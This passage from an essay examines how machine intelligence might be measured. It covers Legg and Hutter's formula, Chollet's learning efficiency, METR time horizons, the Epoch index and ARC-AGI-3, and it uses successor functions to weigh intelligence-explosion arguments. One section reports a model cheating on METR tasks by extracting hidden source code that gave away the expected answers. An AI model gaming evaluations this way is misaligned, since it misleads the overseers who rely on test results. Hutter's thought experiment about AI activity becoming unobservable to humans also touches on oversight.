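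"33 million times" could mean that the new chip performs 33 million times as many operations per second, but that is largely a claim about speed. It could also mean that it takes 33 million of the old chips to do the work of a new one. That would be a real measure, like horsepower for an engine, but it only works for tasks that many weak workers can share. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. If no number of weak players can match a strong one, we can't say how many times better the strong one is by counting weak players.

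On a logarithmic scale, the same history looks modest. A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings, so computers gained 25 points in fifty years. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum target for an intelligence explosion at a machine 100 to 1,000 times above the human level. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or twenty years at the pace of 1972 to 2022. If intelligence grew in line with transistor counts, a thousandfold increase would be ordinary, and we would have no reason to think it would leave people helpless.

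Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the underlying hardware. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are defined on a logarithmic scale, so a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 points for every point the weaker player wins, and a player with an 800-point lead about 100. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in these odds. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure that shows exponential growth, and the odds are one such measure. To meet his second demand, they would also have to show that multiplying the odds at chess by 100 multiplies something important by 100.

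### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

Several researchers have tried to define a mathematical measure of intelligence whose numbers would have a meaning of their own. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

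An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. Their example is a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing 2 is right 64% of the time and guessing 1 only 32%, so an intelligent player would notice the bias and switch to guessing 2.

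The formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe exactly (including their probabilities, if they involve chance) and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
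- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

The limit on total reward determines how much patience counts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round from the start, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads 936 to 900. A general measure needs a rule for comparing such agents. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the comparison depends on the environment, because its rewards must eventually shrink or stop but can do so early or late.

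The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, in an intelligence test, the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58, which examiners would mark wrong.

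Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. The third environment is chess. A chess computer that scores 0, 0 and 1 gets a total of about 0.001. A simple learner that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0 gets 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, about 200 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

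This measure covers everything from random behaviour to a theoretical maximum without using people as the standard. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it difficult to build a practical test from the definition. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score. They suggest that people might not do much better than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Until someone can estimate the human score, we can't use the scale to tell whether a machine exceeds it.

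*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. This weighting is also a problem for the explosion argument, because designing AI is complicated. If an environment that rewards AI design needs a program of 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a brilliant designer and a hopeless one could have practically the same score. Their scores would differ more if the brilliant designer were also better at learning and planning, which help in simple environments. These abilities plausibly go together in people, but they may not in a machine.

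The scale also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and one can set up the measure so that an agent that acts at random scores one half. By this measure, no agent could then be twice as intelligent as a random one, or 100 times as intelligent as a person.

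Hutter accepts that, at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But he points out that a tiny difference in score could decide who survives or holds power in a society of agents close to AIXI, much as split seconds decide races. He doubts that people are already near the limit but can't rule it out.

### The choice of a reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In theory, this is the language of a "reference machine", a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little for measuring the complexity of long strings of data, because a translator program lets one machine run programs written for another. Switching machines adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for all strings.

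But even a constant number of bits can greatly change intelligence scores, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose we choose a language with chess built in, so that the chess environment takes 2 bits and the other two take 10 and 11. The chess computer now scores 0.25 and the learner less than 0.001. This reverses their ranking and makes the chess computer about 320 times as intelligent as the learner.

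Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to any agent that a computer could run. In the environments they use, the first action leads either to "heaven" (the maximum reward forever) or to "hell" (no reward forever). To make AIXI look stupid, one finds out which action it takes first and chooses a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

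The choice of machine can also give a stupid agent a high score. For any routine that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, there is a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from the routine means no reward from then on. With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that follows the routine scores as close to the maximum as we like. If only a fixed number of steps count, there is even a machine on which all agents get the same score, because it scrambles their actions so that their choices make no difference.

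Dominance does not help rank agents by intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whichever choice an agent makes when two agents first act differently, some environment rewards that choice forever and punishes the other forever, so each agent does better than the other in some environments.

Leike and Hutter call the rigged machines unnatural, and the proofs don't show that ordinary programming languages would disagree about ordinary agents. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. A short translator is not enough, because programs for a normal machine can run on the do-nothing machine with few extra bits. Making an agent stick to the routine whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 takes about ten bits. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter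 translators more likely, to see which machines would turn up most often in the long run, but no stable answer exists. One could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes, someone has to choose the standard machine.

The formula therefore still requires a choice of task weights, which is made by choosing a reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) drops the numbers and treats each environment as a vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. An ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments count as a majority, and it prevents the cycles that ordinary majorities can produce, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This method ranks agents without giving differences or ratios between them, and the ranking still depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

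### Hibbard: levels of difficulty

Bill Hibbard objected that success in easy environments counts more than success in difficult ones under Legg and Hutter's measure. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he proposed arranging environments in sets of increasing difficulty and measuring an agent's intelligence by the most difficult set it can pass. An agent that passes the first seven sets and fails the eighth has an intelligence of 7.

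This fits how people judge a mathematician by the hardest theorem she has proved rather than by her average mark in arithmetic. It also means that skill at something difficult, which might include designing AI, could noticeably raise the score. However, the levels give only an order. Level 8 could be barely harder than level 7 or so much harder that no machine will ever reach it, and an agent at level 8 is not twice as intelligent as one at level 4. If we split each level into ten, the same improvement that moved an agent up one level would move it up ten.

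The result also depends on how the scale's designer sorts environments into levels. If every level includes all the tests from lower levels, one odd weakness can hold an agent at level 3 even though it would pass almost everything at level 9. If the levels are separate, a specialist may pass level 9 and fail level 3, and its score will not show the failure.

### Chollet: efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that skill itself is the wrong measure because developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it unlimited training data. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses his formula in words as the speed of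 acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but the first has learned a million times more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if the first system's designers had built in a strategy for such games. Chollet would therefore compare only systems with similar starting knowledge. For comparisons with people, he proposes that this be the knowledge infants seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

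Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of one absolute scale for all possible minds. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and results in these activities correlate, but no one is physically equipped for the surface of Venus. Human thought is similarly specialised. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the *longest* route. Chollet concludes that anyone measuring intelligence must state the range of tasks the measure covers. Within the human range, he sees no reason to think that people are the most efficient learners possible.

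"Twice as intelligent" has a clearer meaning here than on the other scales. If two systems start with the same knowledge and one learns the same skill from half as many examples, it uses examples twice as efficiently. But this efficiency soon reaches a limit, because a system that needs a million examples can halve that number only about twenty times before reaching one. The full formula also requires numbers for built-in knowledge and for how different new tasks are from old ones. Chollet uses program lengths for these, so he needs a reference machine too.

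The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet's tests consist of abstract puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that they may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

For the explosion argument, the level of skill a machine reaches matters more than how much data it needs to get there. A machine that needed a million times more training data than a human engineer would be a poor learner by Chollet's standard, but it could still start an explosion if it then designed much better machines. His measure becomes more relevant if progress in AI depends on solving new problems with little data to learn from. An inefficient learner might then design well only until it had used up the ideas in its training data.

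### What observers would notice

All these measures assume that someone can test the machines. Hutter asks what would happen if nobody could. He imagines a society of intelligent programs (insiders) living in a virtual world, watched by ordinary humans (outsiders).

Suppose the computers running this world get faster, and everything in it speeds up equally. The insiders notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. If they can observe our world, they see it slow down, and its people seem slower, in Hutter's words, "but not dumber". If the speed goes to infinity at a definite date, the insiders can live through an endless future before that date, while the outside world seems to them to stop.

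At first the outsiders see a sped-up society. If it runs a million times faster than ours, one of its years takes about 32 seconds of our time. They can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they keep falling further behind, and eventually their equipment can't keep up. After that they can measure only crude quantities such as heat. The signals inside may also become unreadable, because efficient programs would compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The insiders could send out simplified reports, but only as fast as a human brain can absorb them.

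Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. But a uniform speed-up may not be an intelligence explosion at all. If the insiders would have made the same decisions on slower computers, then by Chalmers's rule they have become faster but no more intelligent.

The effect of the extra computing power depends on how it is used. If it adds inhabitants without making any of them faster, each individual's intelligence stays limited. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions improve when more people take part in them. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants but not their surroundings, they have more time to think between events and should decide better, although they receive less new information for each hour of thought.

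Outsiders could try to separate speed from intelligence by giving the society a problem and limiting the insiders' own working time, for example to one of their years. A correct answer within an hour of our time could reflect speed alone, since at a million times our speed the insiders would have had more than a century to work on it. The outsiders would then set the same problem again after the next upgrade. If the insiders solved it only after the upgrade, with the same information and number of workers, that would be evidence that they had become more intelligent. The insiders could also run this test on themselves, since they would need only a list of unsolved problems and a way to track their working time.

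## Comparing present AI systems with people

Present AI systems run slowly enough for people to follow, so researchers can give them and people the same tasks and compare the results. The results apply only to the people, tasks and conditions tested. Most exaggerated claims about AI test scores come from leaving out one of these.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure for comparing AI systems with people is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

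METR starts with the human times. It hires professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after two hours and eight hours count as four hours. It then runs the AI system several times on every task, has a program score the results, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original curve as

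log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of *t* for which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because a system succeeds more often on easier tasks. METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means making the tasks about five and a half times shorter. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore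 only an extrapolation, but it illustrates that a system described as able to do two-hour tasks may be highly reliable only on much shorter ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several other ways people misread the number. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for two hours, since it is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. It also doesn't mean the AI has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

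A long horizon is also not evidence that an AI system is better than people. METR leaves out failed human attempts, so the standard is a person who finished the task. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks that take such a person 12 hours. If only one engineer in four can finish a task and the AI finishes it in half its runs, the AI is more reliable than the engineers, but its horizon doesn't reflect this. To show that the AI is better, we would need to know how often people succeed at the same tasks, or compare speed and cost.

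Measured horizons have grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. One reason, as METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), is that METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no valid measured time. The other reason is that Opus 4.6 solves almost all the tasks, which leaves too few failures to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

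Cheating can make an even bigger difference. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

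| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

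Even if time horizons were measured exactly, the same proportional increase could represent very different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes people. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A system therefore has to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

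METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace most knowledge workers. He is right that the benchmark can't settle that question, but it is good evidence that AI has improved greatly at self-contained programming tasks.

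AI's time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a project, while an expert who already knows the work may need only a tenth of the time.

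### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models have taken different tests, and averaging the raw scores would favour those that took easy ones, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took more than one. If the same models score 80% on test A and 30% on test B, B is harder. A model that took only B and scored 60% is probably more capable than they are.

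Epoch then fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. In simplified form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together make up the scale.

Epoch's figures are 125.8 for GPT-4 and, as of September 2026, 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The second number is 33% larger, but this doesn't make Astra 33% more intelligent, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every capability and every difficulty, it would predict the same test scores, but GPT-4 would have 25.8 and Astra 67, a number 160% larger.

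The 41-point difference means more than the percentage, because on any one benchmark each extra point multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by a fixed amount. But that follows from Epoch's choice of curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. If so, no such measure can settle whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 41 points are about eight doublings, or a horizon about 300 times as long. Neither this ratio nor the one-third difference in ECI scores measures how many times more intelligent one model is than the other.

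Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes the curves so that readers can convert it back into expected scores. The value also doesn't show whether a model is more or less capable than people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy but would have to guess at advanced science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so one number for people and one for a model can't reproduce the results on both kinds of question.

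### ARC-AGI-3 and the limits of "the system"

The ARC Prize Foundation compares AI systems with people in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation counted the actions taken by about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median count among those who completed it.

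In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one scaffold and 99.9% on another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, which the foundation calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores at different settings for reasoning effort were:

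| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations could raise its models' scores.

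A model can't play without some scaffold, so neither of Astra's scores is the "real" one. The 99.9% score belongs to a system made up of the model, its stored reasoning and the program that manages them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because they all play under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare a model with people, since people don't lose their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

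The same problem arises when we ask whether one system improves on another. Here, changing the scaffold alone added 37 points. Restricting how a model works can also lower its results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on GreaterWrong, puts Astra's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a different set of tasks when the model can't write out its reasoning first.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, so an AI can outperform them only by finishing in fewer actions. Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. With that scaffold, Astra learned these games from less experience than a typical member of the public who finished them, which supports a claim of superiority on these tasks but doesn't show that Astra would beat the best players. ARC Prize also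 points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Scores in ten domains

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues covers a wider range of abilities, with up to 10 points for each of ten domains. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
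| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Fourati reports the second total as 58. The total more than doubled, but three domains did not improve. By this measure GPT-5 matched an educated adult in two domains and fell short in the other eight, so the scores don't support a claim of general superiority. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November 2026, although those scores are for a much older model than GPT-6 Astra.

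The zero score for storing memories again depends on what counts as part of the system. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a model can appear to have lasting memory by looking things up in an external store. If that store is part of the system, the system has some long-term memory even though the model has none.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test that is valid for people may not measure the same property in AI. For example, repeating a long list of digits is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind, but a model that still has the whole list in its input only has to copy it.

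### Faults in the tests

A test is saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. It can no longer distinguish between them, even if they differ greatly on harder problems. A high score can also mean much less than the test's name suggests. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

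Flawed problems lower the highest score a system can earn by answering a test correctly. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on ten of them. A perfect solver scores 90. A system that scores 96 must have given at least six of the wrong answers in the key, perhaps because it had seen the key.

A model's training text may include published test questions. If the model remembers the answers to half the questions and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 70%, and anyone who trusts that score will overestimate the model's ability. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. They can also keep questions private, as METR does with some of its tasks. When another company runs an open-source model for METR, METR requires that the company retain no data.

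Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more generally that people often design benchmarks without any formal notion of validity or reliability. People can then learn little from a system's average accuracy about why it succeeds or how it will do outside the test.

### Which people?

Suppose an AI system solves 70% of a set of engineering problems. An average person solves 5%, a typical engineer 50%, the best engineer 80% and a team of engineers 90%. A typical engineer who can use the AI system solves 85%. The claim that the AI is "better than humans" is true if "humans" means average people or typical engineers working alone, and false otherwise.

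METR's professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. ARC Prize's players came from the general public and had no scratch pad or code interpreter. When Astra played on another scaffold that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Both METR and ARC Prize base their human figures only on people who succeeded, which makes people look better than they would if failures counted.

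An intelligence explosion argument has to compare the AI with whoever could build a machine like it, which is a more demanding comparison. In practice, that means a company whose engineers already use AI. In the example above, the AI outperforms most engineers working alone, but a company would still do better by giving its engineers the AI than by replacing them with it.

### Claims of general superiority

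In late November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi quotes Brown and agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but adds that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Brown's claim is about sets of tasks, so it could be true even if the model were worse than an ordinary assistant at understanding instructions.

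Most tests probably overstate the general ability of AI systems. Automatic scoring is practical only when answers are easy to check, and developers can also train models most effectively on problems of that kind. METR's newest evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, are therefore important for claims about general superiority, because they include tasks that require judgement.

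In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

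These results show that the models METR tested are not better than people at every task. They leave open whether a model could be better at nearly every task, because nobody has compared models with people on a broad enough range of work. Success rates vary greatly even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models.

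## Whether a being superior in everything could fail to build a better one

Suppose an AI system is better than people at everything, including designing AI. It doesn't follow from this alone that the system could build something better than itself.

Chalmers's short argument rules out this failure for machines that people build. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better than the best they can build, and therefore better than itself. But the argument depends on what "better at designing" means and on the premise that people designed the machine.

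### Better results or quicker results

One designer can be better than another by reaching a better design, or by reaching the same design sooner, more cheaply or with fewer mistakes. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than people, but its answers are no more correct than a careful person's. Suppose people need ten years to design an AI that scores 110 on some scale, and could never design one that scores higher. The AI they build can design another 110 in a week, so it is a better designer in the sense of being faster. But if 110 is also the most it can reach, it can't design an AI better than itself. Chalmers's argument works only if "better at designing" means that the machine can reach a higher result than people can.

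A deadline helps the faster designer, but the same deadline has to apply at every step. Suppose that within a year people can build a machine at level 102, and the machine they have already built can build one at level 108. That machine is the better designer, but it falls short of its own level of 110, which people had ten years to reach. To use Chalmers's argument, we would have to give the machine ten years as well.

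In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh denies that speed alone brings intelligence. He adapts an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that a dog might learn to play decently after thousands of years of training, and that nobody can know until someone runs the experiment on a simulated dog. He adds that an Intel 286 chip is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up. The chip is a weak example because live speech recognition has a deadline, while lack of time is not what keeps a dog from playing chess.

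Speed may be enough to support many practical conclusions. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and puts it at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Such a being would be alarming even if people could eventually have designed everything it designs. But this is not the conclusion of Good's argument, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last.

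### Better than people or better than oneself

A designer that gets better results than people has only built better machines than people have, yet some writers go from this to self-improvement without comment. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who start with an AI that has a "better-than-human capacity for AI design" and then describe a feedback loop in which it improves itself. Chalmers's argument justifies that step only where its premises hold.

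The target of building something more intelligent than people is the same for every builder, but the target of building something more intelligent than oneself rises with the builder's ability, so a more able builder may find it harder to reach. Similarly, a stronger weightlifter can lift more kilograms but a smaller multiple of his own weight. A lifter who weighs 60 kilograms and lifts 150 has lifted 2.5 times his own weight, while a much stronger lifter who weighs 150 kilograms and lifts 240 has lifted only 1.6 times his.

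### The successor function

Let *d*(*x*) be the intelligence of the best successor that a system of intelligence *x* can build. Chalmers defines the same function for any measurable capacity. Nobody knows what it looks like for intelligence, but an invented example can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises:

*d*(*x*) = 60 + 0.5*x*

Put people at 100, counting everyone who works on AI as one designer with a fixed budget and deadline. Assume also that a higher score means better results at every task. People can then build a machine of 60 + 50 = 110. That machine can build one of 115, which can build one of 117.5, and so on:

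100 → 110 → 115 → 117.5 → 118.75 → …

Every machine in this line builds a more intelligent one, as Good predicted. But the distance to 120 halves each time (20, 10, 5, 2.5, …), so intelligence is about 119.98 after ten generations and never reaches 120. That limit is the fixed point of the function, where the best successor is only as intelligent as its builder, since 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 120.

Walsh makes the same point when he says that a system might improve itself infinitely often while its total improvement stays within a limit. He says that if each gain is half the one before, the system will never more than double its intelligence. Strictly, the gains can never total more than twice the first gain. Here the first gain is 10 points, so all the gains together add up to 20. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. Which pattern is more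 realistic depends on how gains change over the generations.

Chalmers's short argument holds at every step of this line. People can build at most a 110 machine. That machine is a better designer than people, so its best design is above 110. The 110 machine can build at most a 115 machine, which is a better designer than the 110 machine, so its best design is above 115. In general, if greater intelligence always means a higher *d*(*x*), and people can build something more intelligent than themselves, each machine in the line can build something more intelligent than itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes Good's idea as a repeatable process in which each successive system should become more capable, and the example fits that description without producing an explosion.

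Suppose that a being with an intelligence of 120 arose some other way, perhaps by evolution on another planet. It beats people at everything. That includes design, because it can build a 120 and people can build only a 110, but it can't build anything better than itself. A being at 130 is further ahead of people and can build a 125, which no machine in the human line will ever match, but the 125 is still less intelligent than its builder.

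Even a being *far* superior to people could fail to build a better one. A being at 1,000 could build a machine at 560, which is about five times as high as the best that people can build but only a little over half as high as the being itself. Chalmers's argument fails in these cases because people could not have built the being.

A program can copy itself, so it can always build at least its equal. The cases of 130 and 1,000 therefore describe only beings that can't be copied. If we account for copying by replacing *d*(*x*) with *x* wherever *x* is larger, a program at 130 can build another 130 but nothing better. Many copies working together might do more. If together they design as well as a single designer at 150, they can build a machine of 135, which surpasses each copy but not the group.

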